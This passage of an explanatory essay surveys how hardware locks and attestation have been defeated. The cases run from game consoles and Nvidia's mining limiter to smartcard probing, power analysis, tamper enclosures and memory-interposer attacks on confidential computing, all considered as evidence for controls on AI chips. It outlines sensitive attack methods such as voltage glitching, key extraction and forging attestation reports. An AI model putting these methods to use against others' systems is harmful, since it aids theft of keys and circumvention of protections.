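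This is an ordinary programming error called a buffer overflow. Most modern software has defences that make it harder to exploit, but Temkin thought the designers had left these defences out to keep the start-up program simple and save space. To exploit the error, an owner needed only a computer, a cable and a way to start the recovery mode, such as briefly connecting a pin on the controller socket to ground.

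Nvidia's chip had fuses that could be used to correct the start-up program. The last fuse blown at the factory blocked further corrections, presumably to keep owners from making their own, but this also prevented Nintendo from repairing the consoles it had sold. Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018) reported that by July 2018 new consoles were arriving with the correction already in place. PC Perspective's *thou shalt not have unapproved fun on thy nintendo switch* (2018) put the number already sold in the tens of millions. Nintendo could still ban people from its online service if it caught them playing copied games, because that check ran on its own computers.

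### The Xbox One's twelve years

The Xbox One, launched in November 2013, was by far the hardest of these consoles to break. In his talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) explained that Microsoft designed it to distrust everything read from the flash memory, the hard disk and even the main memory. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) reports that in another talk he compared the task to building a nuclear shelter on hostile territory.

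Each layer of software had its own protection, and Microsoft could replace any of them. According to Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the decryption keys changed between versions, so breaking one version did not let an attacker read the next. In 2024 hackers released Collateral Damage, an exploit that worked through an app called Game Script. It gave them control of the part of the system that runs apps, on both the Xbox One and the newer Series X and S. Games ran separately, so the exploit did not allow piracy. Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw and withdrew the app.

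Microsoft could not replace the first start-up program, which ran on a separate security processor inside the main chip. It kept this program to about 19 kilobytes, reviewed it heavily and disabled the connections engineers normally use to watch a running chip. Random pauses made it hard to time a glitch. The security processor also divided its memory into regions, so code running in one could not freely use another.

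In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss that got past all these protections. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes two brief drops in the chip's supply voltage during a single start. The first makes the processor skip the instructions that switch on memory protection. The second disrupts the processor while it copies part of the next loader from flash memory, making it jump into data the attacker placed there. Gaasedelen then controls the console before it has checked a signature, and he can decrypt all its software.

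Each drop succeeds about one time in a hundred, so both succeed about once in 10,000 starts. At one start per second, that would take nearly three hours on average. Finding the right timing took millions more starts. Gaasedelen could not watch the program directly, so he followed its progress through small changes in power use and other signals, using equipment he built himself.

No update can fix Bliss, but it works only on the original 2013 model. *Hardening With Hardware*, a set of Microsoft slides (Weston, 2018), lists protection against glitches as a feature of the later Xbox One X. TechSpot mentioned speculation that someone might turn Bliss into a chip that owners could install, but considered the practical threat to Microsoft limited because newer consoles had largely replaced the Xbox One. Protection that outlasts a console's commercial life is enough for a company trying to sell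 games.

The console's protection lasted partly because of its design, but also because Microsoft offered a developer mode in which owners could run their own apps, so hobbyists had less reason to attack it. Steil had similarly noticed that the open-source programmers who attacked the first Xbox left alone the PlayStation 2, on which Sony officially supported Linux.

### The newest consoles

The Xbox Series X and S, launched in 2020, use a security design based on the Xbox One's. The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a blog post, says they have a second security core and circuits that detect glitches, and that the Bliss attack does not work on them. The Collateral Damage exploit did work on them, but it gave control only of the part of the system that runs apps.

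Hackers have had more success with the PlayStation 5, also from 2020. By 2022 they could take over the operating system on consoles with older software, and in 2024 they released an attack on the hypervisor in the earliest versions of that software. Sony had already fixed these flaws, so the attacks worked only for owners who had not installed the updates. Within days of the release of Nintendo's Switch 2 in June 2025, a researcher had run his own code inside one of its ordinary programs, but this gave him no control over the operating system.

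### How long the locks lasted

In the table, a full break is one that let owners run their own code with control of the whole console. The Xbox 360 has two rows because Microsoft could repair the first flaw but not the second.

| Console | Launch | Full break | Time | Method | Could the maker repair consoles already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | November 2001 | Early 2002 | About 4 months | Key read from a wire | No |
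| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | Late 2006 | About 1 year | Hypervisor bug | Yes |
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | August 2011 | 5 years 9 months | Reset pulse | No |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | December 2010 | 4 years 1 month | Repeated signature number | Only in part |
| Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 1 year 1 month | Error in the fixed start-up program | No |
| Xbox One (2013 model) | November 2013 | March 2026 | 12 years 4 months | Two voltage drops | No |

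How long a console's lock lasted depended on how hard people tried to break it as well as on its design. Sony originally let owners install Linux on the PlayStation 3, then left this option out of a slimmer model in 2009 and removed it from older consoles in 2010. Bushing and colleagues argued that the time to break its lock should be counted from when Sony closed the system, which would cut it from four years to about one. In their list of a dozen devices, people had usually broken the lock to run Linux or their own programs, and piracy had followed.

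The table also includes only breaks that somebody announced. Hobbyists like to publish, but a company selling modified consoles might keep its method secret as long as it could. Temkin disclosed the Switch flaw partly because another group was already planning to sell a similar attack.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Consoles control which programs may run. In 2021 Nvidia tried slowing a graphics card down for one use while still letting owners run any program on it. Gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards because people were using them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid out new coins for solving computational puzzles. In February, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at about half its normal speed. It also announced a separate line of processors for miners.

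Nvidia said its software would look for "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm, without saying which. The algorithm is easy to recognise because its memory use is unusually regular. Each attempt at a puzzle makes 64 reads of 128 bytes, or 8,192 bytes, from scattered places in a table several gigabytes long. An RTX 3060 can read about 360 billion bytes a second, enough for roughly 44 million attempts. The limiter cut this mining rate by about half but left games at full speed, unlike the reductions Nvidia later made to its AI chips to comply with export rules.

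Nvidia said that the driver (the software through which a computer controls the card), the chip and the card's firmware checked one another, so that owners could not simply remove the mining limit. But in March 2021, less than three weeks after the card went on sale, Nvidia itself released a test driver for developers that let some RTX 3060s mine at full speed. The cards accepted it because it was a genuine Nvidia driver. The company withdrew the driver, explaining that it included code meant for internal development, but people had already made copies.

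In May, Nvidia began selling a revised RTX 3060 that would not work with the old driver, and extended the limit to new versions of several faster cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate". In August, the developers of NBMiner, a mining program, found a way to mine at about 70 per cent of full speed. Users could adjust how hard the program worked the card, but setting it too high triggered the limiter. Other programs mined Ethereum at a reduced rate and used the card's spare capacity to mine another currency that the limiter did not restrict.

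In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full mining speed on most of the limited cards, and NBMiner soon did the same. The limit had lasted about 15 months from the first card's launch. On 15 September Ethereum switched to a system that did not need mining, which removed the main reason for the limiter. In October users found that Nvidia's new driver no longer applied the limit.

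This kind of limiter is harder to make effective than a console's signature check, which can reject any program without a valid signature. The limiter had to recognise mining among programs it otherwise allowed. Miners could vary how their software used the card and see immediately whether the card slowed down, much as Blaze could test false LEAFs on his own card. They also had a financial reason to keep trying, and one programmer's success helped everyone who downloaded the software.

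The episode is weak evidence of how long a more expensive control would last, because Nvidia was trying to steer ordinary buyers towards different products and could accept a limit that some of them evaded. For much of the period the limiter did reduce what miners got from each card. But it did not end the shortage, and prices stayed well above Nvidia's recommended levels throughout 2021.

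## Opening the chip: physical attacks and protective enclosures

Most people who hacked consoles left the chip in its package and worked from outside, through its wires, power supply or software. An attacker with more equipment can open the package and work on the circuit itself, and may then be able to read a key directly even if the software has no flaws.

### From the package to the wires

A 1990s smartcard stored its keys in a small memory on the same chip as its processor. Anderson and Kuhn's *Tamper Resistance* describes how amateurs exposed the chip. They cut away the plastic behind it, then dissolved the resin with a strong acid and washed off the residue, repeating the acid and the wash five to ten times until the silicon was bare. The chip still worked afterwards. The tools cost $30 at a pharmacy, and undergraduates did this with school chemistry.

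The attacker then needs a circuit diagram, which he can make by etching away a spare chip one layer at a time, photographing each layer, and using software to turn the pictures into a diagram. Once he has located the data bus (the wires between the memory and the processor), he can rest a fine needle on it and record the data it carries.

A focused ion beam workstation makes this easier. Pay-TV pirates used one to disconnect most of a card's processor, leaving only the part that steps through the memory addresses in order. The chip then read out its whole memory, which they could record with a single needle.

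Newer chips bury their wires under many layers of metal, but silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so an attacker can attack the chip from the back. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) used a laser microscope built for finding manufacturing faults. Software trained on a sample chip with a known key learned which parts of the image revealed the key, so nobody had to map the circuit first.

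In a forum discussion of AI chips, jonathan h estimated that one ion-beam modification would cost under $1,000, for less than an hour on a rented machine and about a day of preparation. He is connected with TamperSec, a company developing protective enclosures, so he has a commercial interest in the threat being taken seriously. *Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump* (2017) gives rental prices starting at $50 but says that using the machine takes a lot of training. His estimate also leaves out the work of finding the right wire among the billions of transistors on an AI processor.

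### Reading a key from power use

A chip's power use varies slightly with the data it is processing. In the late 1990s the cryptographer Paul Kocher and his colleagues showed how to recover a key from these variations, using a method called differential power analysis. To attack a chip with a 128-bit AES key, the attacker follows these steps:

1. He records the power use while the chip encrypts thousands of known messages.
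2. He guesses one byte of the key, which has only 256 possible values.
3. For each message, he uses the guess to predict one bit that the chip must have computed along the way.
4. He sorts the recordings into two groups, according to whether the predicted bit is 0 or 1, and subtracts one group's average from the other's.

If the guess is right, the averages differ slightly at the moment when the chip handled that bit, while a wrong guess leaves almost no difference because its predictions have little to do with what the chip did. Guessing a 16-byte key one byte at a time takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with 2¹²⁸ for trying every key. Random noise falls with the square root of the number of recordings, so four times as many recordings halve it. An oscilloscope and an ordinary computer are enough to attack a poorly protected chip, and a small coil can pick up electromagnetic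 emissions that serve the same purpose.

Emissions can also matter at the scale of a building. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded rooms and racks around the machines that hold a sensitive AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

### The Infineon chip

In February 2010 the American engineer Christopher Tarnovsky showed that he could read the secrets in Infineon's SLE 66 CL PE, a security chip used in PCs, satellite receivers and game accessories. The chip family had passed testing under the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. Tarnovsky (2008) reported in *Security Failures In Secure Devices* that he had spent ten years doing anti-piracy work and reverse engineering for NDS, which made pay-TV cards.

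Tarnovsky (2010), in *Deconstructing a ‘Secure’ Processor*, began by dissolving the package, photographing the layers and checking for a protective mesh. The Infineon chip had one, a web of fine wires that disabled the chip if someone disturbed them. Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, reports that Tarnovsky mapped the mesh, worked out where to bridge it, and slipped needles through to the data bus. The instructions on the bus were unencrypted. CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked* reports that he also had to avoid traps in the chip's software.

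The attack took him six months according to CBS News, or about nine according to Wilson. He used up many chips and needles, and time on an electron microscope cost $350 an hour. Such a microscope cost around $70,000 to buy, according to LinuxSecurity's *Infineon SLE66 Chip Cracked By Expert At Black Hat Conference*. He spent most of those months learning, and told Wilson, "Once you know what to do, it's not incredibly hard."

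Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible, that few people had the skill, and that an attacker would get into only one computer. This is a fair answer for a PC, whose security chip has its own keys, but not for a pay-TV company that puts the same secret in every card.

### Cheaper tools, newer chips

Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, launched a chip called the RP2350 in August 2024. The chip had secure boot and circuits that halted it when they detected a disturbance in the supply voltage. The company offered $10,000 to anyone who could read a secret from the chip's permanent memory. Nobody succeeded in the first month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the contest to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports four winning entries and a further attack by a firm the company had hired.

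Aedan Cullen exploited one of the chip's safety checks. Just before reading its security settings, the chip reads a fixed number from the same memory, because its designers assumed that a power fault would spoil both readings. But when the memory lost power, it kept returning the last value read. Cullen cut the power just after the chip had read the fixed number, so the chip took that number as its settings. That number happened to switch on the debugging connection, through which he could read the secret.

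Kévin Courdesses ground away part of the package and fired a laser pulse at the back of the silicon. The pulse did not set off the voltage detectors, and it made the chip check the signature on a genuine program and then run his own. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), home-built laser equipment of this kind now costs less than €1,000.

The security firm IOActive attacked the memory itself. The RP2350 stores its keys in antifuses, tiny links that the manufacturer can connect but never disconnect, and many engineers had considered these very hard to read. Under an ion beam, connected and unconnected links look different. The images showed whether at least one link in each neighbouring pair was connected, and IOActive expected that further work could tell which one. The team had tested the method only on a 40-nanometre chip, made with an older process than those used for AI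 processors (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025, *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*).

*Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes five attacks that defeated secure boot on Raspberry Pi's RP2350 despite its countermeasures. The company lowered its estimates of how well its detectors worked and how much a laser attack cost. The RP2350 is a general-purpose chip, so these results don't show that a certified security module would fall as easily. In 2025 Raspberry Pi began a second contest to break an encryption program hardened against power analysis.

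### Pay television: the long fight

A pay-TV broadcaster scrambles each channel with a key that changes every few seconds, and sends the next key, encrypted, along with the picture. The subscriber's card decrypts the key and passes it to the decoder.

Some systems used the DS5002FP, a processor that a European signals security agency had called the most secure on general sale. It stored its program in ordinary memory outside the chip, encrypted with a key unique to each chip. In the mid-1990s Markus Kuhn broke it with a personal computer and about $300 of equipment, after less than three months' work in a student laboratory.

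Kuhn couldn't read the encrypted instructions, but he could replace them with guesses and watch what the processor did. He was looking for the instruction that sends a byte to the chip's output pins. Two bytes identify it, so there were 65,536 combinations, and at 300 tries a second, testing them all took under four minutes. He then tried all 256 values of the next byte and recorded the output, which gave him the complete decryption table for one memory address. Neighbouring addresses went faster because he already knew part of the answer. He could then write a short program in encrypted form that made the chip output its whole memory. One version of the chip had a metal layer on top to stop needles, but this didn't block his attack because it required no contact with the silicon.

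Broadcasters used the television signal to stop pirate cards from working. A counterfeit card often handled only the commands its maker had seen in use, so a broadcaster could defeat it by using another command that genuine cards obeyed. Broadcasters also sent messages to disable genuine cards that pirates had reprogrammed. In the best-known case, the American company DirecTV spent months sending its cards small pieces of code that seemed harmless on their own. On 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, it used them to disable pirates' cards, about 100,000 by common estimates. Pirates then sold circuit boards that got some of the cards working again.

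When the broadcaster had no countermeasures left, it mailed new cards to its subscribers and stopped sending keys that the old ones could use. DirecTV did this several times, and the cards it issued from 2002 resisted attack much better than the earlier ones. Replacing cards is expensive but affordable. If a card costs $10 to make and deliver and lasts three years, it adds about 28 cents to each monthly bill.

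This worked because the secrets were in a cheap part that the broadcaster could replace by post without replacing the expensive decoder. Live television also loses its value quickly, so a pirate has to keep the system broken to sell next week's football, whereas one decrypted film can be copied for everyone.

New cards could not stop card sharing, though. A subscriber with a genuine card can forward the channel keys over the internet without breaking the card. This takes only a few bytes every few seconds, and other people's decoders can use the keys immediately. Broadcasters responded by pairing each card with one decoder and encrypting the link between them, but pirates can still retransmit the decoded picture.

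### Modules that respond to intrusion

A smartcard has no battery, so it cannot react to an attacker while it is unplugged, but a tamper-responding module has its own battery and can. IBM's µABYSS, an early design, wrapped a processor, memory, sensors and battery in four layers of 80-micrometre-thick wire. Hard epoxy filled the gaps, with silica mixed in to make it difficult to machine. If a drill broke the wire or an acid short-circuited it, the module erased its keys.

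The battery can be small. By 1996, a memory chip could retain its contents on less than one microampere. Ten years at one microampere uses about 88 milliampere-hours, less than half the capacity of a common coin cell.

Anderson and Kuhn report that memory chips can hold their contents after the power is cut, for many seconds at room temperature and for minutes or even hours in liquid nitrogen. According to *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), an attacker succeeds if the data last long enough for him to copy them. Designers therefore add sensors for temperature, radiation, light and unusual voltages.

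Sensors can also give false alarms. One family of smartcard chips had a circuit that detected an unusually slow clock, a sign that someone was stepping through the program. But the clock also fluctuated whenever a card was switched on, which caused so many false alarms that the card's operating system stopped using the circuit.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes exploring enclosures that need no battery. The device would compute its key from electrical measurements of the enclosure, so if someone cut the wall, the measurements would change and the device could no longer compute the key. But this calculation may take seconds, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), so a running device would still need sensors that respond within milliseconds.

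### Certificates and the IBM 4758

American buyers compare such modules by their rating under FIPS 140, a government standard that NIST first issued in 1994 and has revised twice. It has four levels:

| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, with circuits that erase keys if someone opens a cover or door |
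| 4 | A complete envelope that detects entry from any direction and erases keys, and protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures |

Simpler products offer only tamper resistance and tamper evidence. The nShield Edge has epoxy around its circuits and a security seal on its case, according to Entrust's *Physical Security*. At the time of *Technical Options*, only four devices had the top rating, Level 4, all from IBM or a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, but it was unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a state. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes one of them as the first cloud-ready server certified at Level 4.

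IBM's earlier 4758 had the same rating for its hardware. Banks used it to hold keys that nobody was supposed to see, and its software exported keys only in encrypted form. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University showed how a bank employee with permission to combine key parts could get the keys out. The attack required about 20 minutes with the module, a $995 circuit board and roughly two days of computing.

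The software was vulnerable because it still accepted keys for DES, whose 56 bits had become too short, alongside much stronger ones. The employee could create thousands of DES keys inside the module, have it encrypt the same known text with each, and then search for any one of the keys. With 2¹⁴ (16,384) keys to find, a search succeeds after about 2⁵⁶ ÷ 2¹⁴ = 2⁴² tries, which takes about 37 hours at 33 million tries a second. Finally, he could have the module export its strong keys encrypted under the key he had found. The software permitted each command, so the mesh and sensors had no intrusion to detect. IBM corrected the software the next year.

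### A box for a hot server

Banking modules are small and use little power, but an AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to leave the enclosure. *Technical Options* considers a thin barrier between the chip and its cooler, which would have to conduct heat extremely well. A larger box could let air in through metal foam that blocks any straight path for a probe. With liquid cooling, the coolant could circulate entirely inside the box and pass its heat to a second liquid at the wall.

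Cables have to cross the wall too. An H100 exchanges about 900 billion bytes a second with neighbouring chips, and anyone could tap those links outside the box. Encrypting the traffic at about 75 operations per byte would take

900 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3 per cent

of the chip's computing capacity. The alternative is to put all the connected chips in one box, but then a technician can't replace a failed chip without opening it. If each chip had a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure would be 34 per cent in a box of eight and over 97 per cent in a rack of 72. The manufacturer could include spares. A larger box would still give an attacker more chips for each successful break-in.

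The right response to an alarm depends on the rule being enforced. Erasing keys is enough to protect secrets. To stop someone from using the chip without its restrictions, the enclosure must disable it permanently, for example by connecting thousands of antifuses. False alarms then become expensive. If 10,000 boxes held eight chips each and one box in a thousand gave a false alarm each year, the owners would lose 80 working chips annually.

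Destroying a chip reliably is difficult. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) reports eight tests of small explosive charges on Nvidia P100 processors. Some arrangements pulverised the chip, but three left it intact or had no clear effect. The tests did not include a sensor to trigger the charge, and any product would need permits for storage and transport. Data may also remain readable after a chip is damaged. *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM* (2026) describes using an electron microscope to recover crash data from a severely damaged car safety module.

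There is little public evidence that complete enclosures for AI hardware work. jonathan h says TamperSec is developing them, but he gives no test results. The tests of one radio-based intrusion detector cited in *Technical Options* used only metal probes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes the evidence of practical success as limited. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still have to design and manufacture. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) make a proposal in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that depends on such an enclosure, but they expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

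*Technical Options* concludes that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but that the cost of opening each additional one is hard to estimate. That cost, m in the formula F/N + m, determines whether a state could open thousands of enclosures or only a few.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, American officials worried that a local commander under pressure might use a nuclear weapon without permission, or that an ally might seize weapons stationed on its territory. President Kennedy ordered that the 7,000 American weapons then in countries from Turkey to Germany come under positive control or be removed. The military fitted weapons with code locks, which developed into permissive action links (PALs).

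Anderson and Kuhn pieced together from open sources how the military protects nuclear weapons. The military considers PALs sufficient only when they are deep inside a large, complex weapon, and it keeps simpler weapons in containers with their own sensors. If a thief breaks in, other mechanisms make the weapon unusable. The devices that hold the codes also destroy themselves. After tests showed that chip fragments a millimetre across could survive, programmers split each key into two parts and stored them more than a millimetre apart.

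Even so, armed forces guard the weapons and the code devices, inspectors arrive without notice, and competing laboratories try to break the designs. A senior official who read a draft of Anderson and Kuhn's paper agreed that nobody can keep a chip's contents from a capable, motivated opponent, and that "at most one can impose cost and delay". Delay helps when soldiers are on their way to recover a stolen weapon, but it helps much less against a buyer who can keep a chip in his own laboratory for years.

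The closest nuclear parallel to a chip sold to a stranger is a seismometer that had to monitor a test ban from a rival's territory. Engineers put the seismometers in a steel tube, lowered it into a borehole and filled the hole with concrete. The seismometers could usually detect an attempt to reach them, and inspectors also made random visits.

*Technical Options* suggests that the kinds of seals and cameras used to monitor nuclear materials could protect AI chips at sites inspectors can visit. People have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, but defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips undetected would probably be difficult.

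## Chips that vouch for their own software

Remote attestation lets a chip send a signed report on its software to someone who may be unable to inspect the machine in person. A film studio can use these reports to check players in viewers' homes, and a company can use them to check a server it rents.

### From the factory to a signed report

AMD's EPYC server processors are a good example. One server usually runs many virtual machines, which are simulated computers that different customers rent. A small, separate processor inside the EPYC chip produces reports on them. As Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, the reports depend on a secret that is different in every chip. In outline, attestation takes six steps:

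1. AMD puts the secret in the chip at manufacture. The chip derives a private signing key from it, and AMD issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When a customer's virtual machine starts, the small processor computes a hash of its initial contents. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
3. The customer supplies a new random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a current one.
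4. The small processor signs a report containing the measurement, the random number, the machine's settings and the version of its own firmware.
5. The customer checks the signature with the chip's public key, then checks the chain of certificates that links this key to AMD's root key.
6. If the measurement matches the expected software and the firmware is recent enough, the customer sends the virtual machine his data or decryption keys.

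The customer never examines the chip itself, and the signature proves only that someone used a key that AMD had certified. Anyone who extracts that key can write a report containing the measurement of approved software and sign it on a laptop, and the report will pass every check in step 5. The same key can sign reports for any number of other machines, including unprotected ones, so extracting one key can amount to a class break even though every chip has its own. A customer might notice a thousand servers using the same chip's certificate, but only if it kept a record of the certificates they presented.

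### Streaming films

Google's Widevine and Microsoft's PlayReady, two of the main DRM systems for streaming, use a simpler form of attestation to restrict the owners of phones, televisions and computers. Each approved device uses its own secret key to identify itself when it requests a film. The streaming service checks the device's identity and security level, then sends keys for the picture qualities that level allows.

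Widevine has three levels. At L1, the device decrypts the film and processes the video inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the processor that the owner's software cannot read. At L2, the TEE handles only the decryption. L3 relies on software that hides its keys in deliberately confusing code. PlayReady's SL3000 level requires a TEE, while SL2000 allows software protection. Services commonly reserve 4K video for the hardware levels and may limit an L3 phone to standard definition.

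The software levels have been easier to break. In January 2019 David Buchanan announced that he had broken Widevine L3 after a few evenings' work. In 2024 the Polish researcher Adam Gowdiak showed he could extract film keys from PlayReady's software protection on Windows, for services including Netflix. Hardware levels have been broken too. At a conference in 2021, Qi Zhao presented an attack on Widevine L1 that used flaws in the software inside the TEE of some Qualcomm phone chips.

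A streaming service can refuse a compromised device the next time it requests a film, which protects the whole catalogue at once, whereas AACS could protect only new discs. But if the flaw affects a whole model, refusing that model cuts off every customer who owns one. Researchers in France extracted the L3 key from a Nexus 5, a phone that Google had launched in 2013 and no longer updated, and found that several services, including Netflix, still sent films to it. The services were probably willing to risk some low-resolution copies to keep customers with old phones.

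### Ultra HD Blu-ray on a PC

The licensing rules for Ultra HD Blu-ray discs required PC players to run inside Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a TEE that protects part of a program from everything else on the computer, including the operating system. This was meant to prevent people from reading a player's keys in the PC's memory, as people had done with earlier discs. The main player to support SGX was CyberLink's PowerDVD, one of the programs whose keys AACS LA had revoked in 2007.

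Intel left SGX out of the consumer processors it launched in 2021. Computers with these processors could not play Ultra HD discs with PowerDVD, and CyberLink advised customers who wanted to watch them to keep their older machines. *SGX.Fail*, a 2022 paper by Stephan van Schaik, Daniel Genkin and others, described extracting PowerDVD's keys from SGX. By then people had been copying Ultra HD discs by other means for about five years, so the extraction probably made little difference to piracy.

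Owners who had bought a suitable processor, screen and drive could not play their discs on their next computer because Intel had changed its plans. A rule that depends on one company's hardware feature can be enforced only while the company keeps making that feature.

### Rented servers and encrypted memory

Intel kept SGX in its server processors and also developed TDX, which, like AMD's SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine. The industry calls this confidential computing. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that it can prevent a cloud provider from seeing what its customers compute, and can produce a signed statement that the server ran the code they wanted.

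A server's memory chips plug into slots outside the processor, where someone could tap the wires, so the processor encrypts protected data before writing it to memory. SGX on home computers could protect only 512 megabytes. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel raised the limit to a terabyte for servers by using a weaker form of encryption.

The weaker form is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. For example, if the number 5 at a certain address always becomes 83, an attacker who sees 83 there twice knows that the value is the same both times. If they once got the processor to write a 5 there, they also know that the value is 5. With enough known values, they can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to values without learning the encryption key.

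The server versions also gave up the guarantee that a read from memory returns the latest data written there. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If someone blocks a write, the old data remain in memory and still decrypt correctly.

### Four attacks on the memory wires

Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers announced four attacks that exploited these weaknesses. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which the server's owner normally has. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

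| Attack | Year | Memory | Processors | Cost of equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | Intel's third-generation Xeon | Up to $1,000 | Extracted an SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | Intel's third-generation Xeon; AMD processors with SEV-SNP | About $50 | Read and changed protected memory |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | DDR5 | Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD's Zen 5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted Intel attestation keys |
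| DDRop | 2026 | DDR5 | Intel processors with TDX or server SGX; AMD processors with SEV-SNP | $159 in parts | Produced false Intel attestation reports |

WireTap only observed the memory traffic. The researchers slowed the connection so that a second-hand instrument could record it, and built a dictionary of encrypted values. They extracted the attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. SecurityWeek reports that the machine had fully trusted status, so anyone checking its reports would have had no reason to reject them.

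Battering RAM interfered with the traffic by making two memory addresses lead to the same place. Keysight (2025) reports that it made an AMD server attest that a machine with a backdoor was genuine. SecurityWeek reported that the board worked only with DDR4, but that its designers thought a more advanced one might work with DDR5 because the underlying weakness remained.

TEE.fail extended the listening attack to DDR5 memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. On Intel's processors, the program that holds the machine's certified key keeps its working data in encrypted memory. When the program signed, the pattern of memory reads revealed the secret random number used in the signature. Anyone who knows that number can calculate the private key,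 as the PlayStation 3 hackers did when Sony used the same number twice. The researchers needed only one signature to get the key, and could then certify attestation keys of their own and sign reports for machines with no protection.

AMD's attestation key was a harder target because a separate processor inside the chip signs the reports. Chuang and colleagues instead took signing keys from an encryption program running inside a protected virtual machine. An AMD feature hides encrypted memory from the server's operating system, but it could not hide the signals on the wires between the processor and memory.

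The DDRop attack uses a board that makes a memory module ignore selected writes, so the processor goes on using old data that the attacker prepared. The board runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install. On Intel's TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues replaced the measurement of their own virtual machine with that of a legitimate one, and the processor signed the false report with its genuine key. In TDX's default mode, they could also read another customer's memory and then restore it without changing the victim's attestation status. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that no earlier attack had broken the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

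### Borrowed reports from Nvidia chips

In 2023, Nvidia extended confidential computing to AI work by shipping it with the H100, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. A protected virtual machine on the server's main processor sends encrypted data to the H100, which decrypts it internally. The customer has to check two reports, one from the Intel or AMD processor about the virtual machine and one from the H100 about itself.

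An H100 keeps its main memory in the same package as its processor, so nobody can put an interposer between them as they can in a server's memory slot. But Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation without a key from the Nvidia chip. They used a stolen Intel key to fake the virtual machine's report, and presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They did this while running two applications, one of them a chatbot interface, without any TEE protection.

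The Nvidia report accurately described the chip that signed it, but that chip was not doing the customer's work. Anyone who relies on such reports to learn what an AI chip is doing must therefore also trust the ordinary processor beside it.

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research on a related problem in the connection between customer and server. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a customer can check a genuine server's report and still send data to a malicious machine, because the check verifies the software but not which machine is at the other end. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately. Location checks for AI chips that rely on attestation must deal with the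 same kind of diversion.

### Attacks that need only software

Shen and Qin attacked AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, and extracted the root secret behind the attestation key without needing physical access to the server.

AMD had designed the key to limit the damage from old, flawed firmware. The chip never gives its firmware the root secret. Instead, it passes the secret repeatedly through a one-way hash function, H, and gives the firmware only the result. In simplified form:

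S₂₅₅ = root secret, S₂₅₄ = H(S₂₅₅), S₂₅₃ = H(S₂₅₄), and so on.

Firmware with security version 21 gets the key S₂₁, the result of 234 hashes, and version 20 gets S₂₀, the result of 235. The newer firmware can work out the older key with one more hash, but the older firmware cannot reverse a hash to get the newer key. A hacker who takes over version 20 therefore cannot sign a report as version 21, so customers can protect themselves by refusing reports from version 20.

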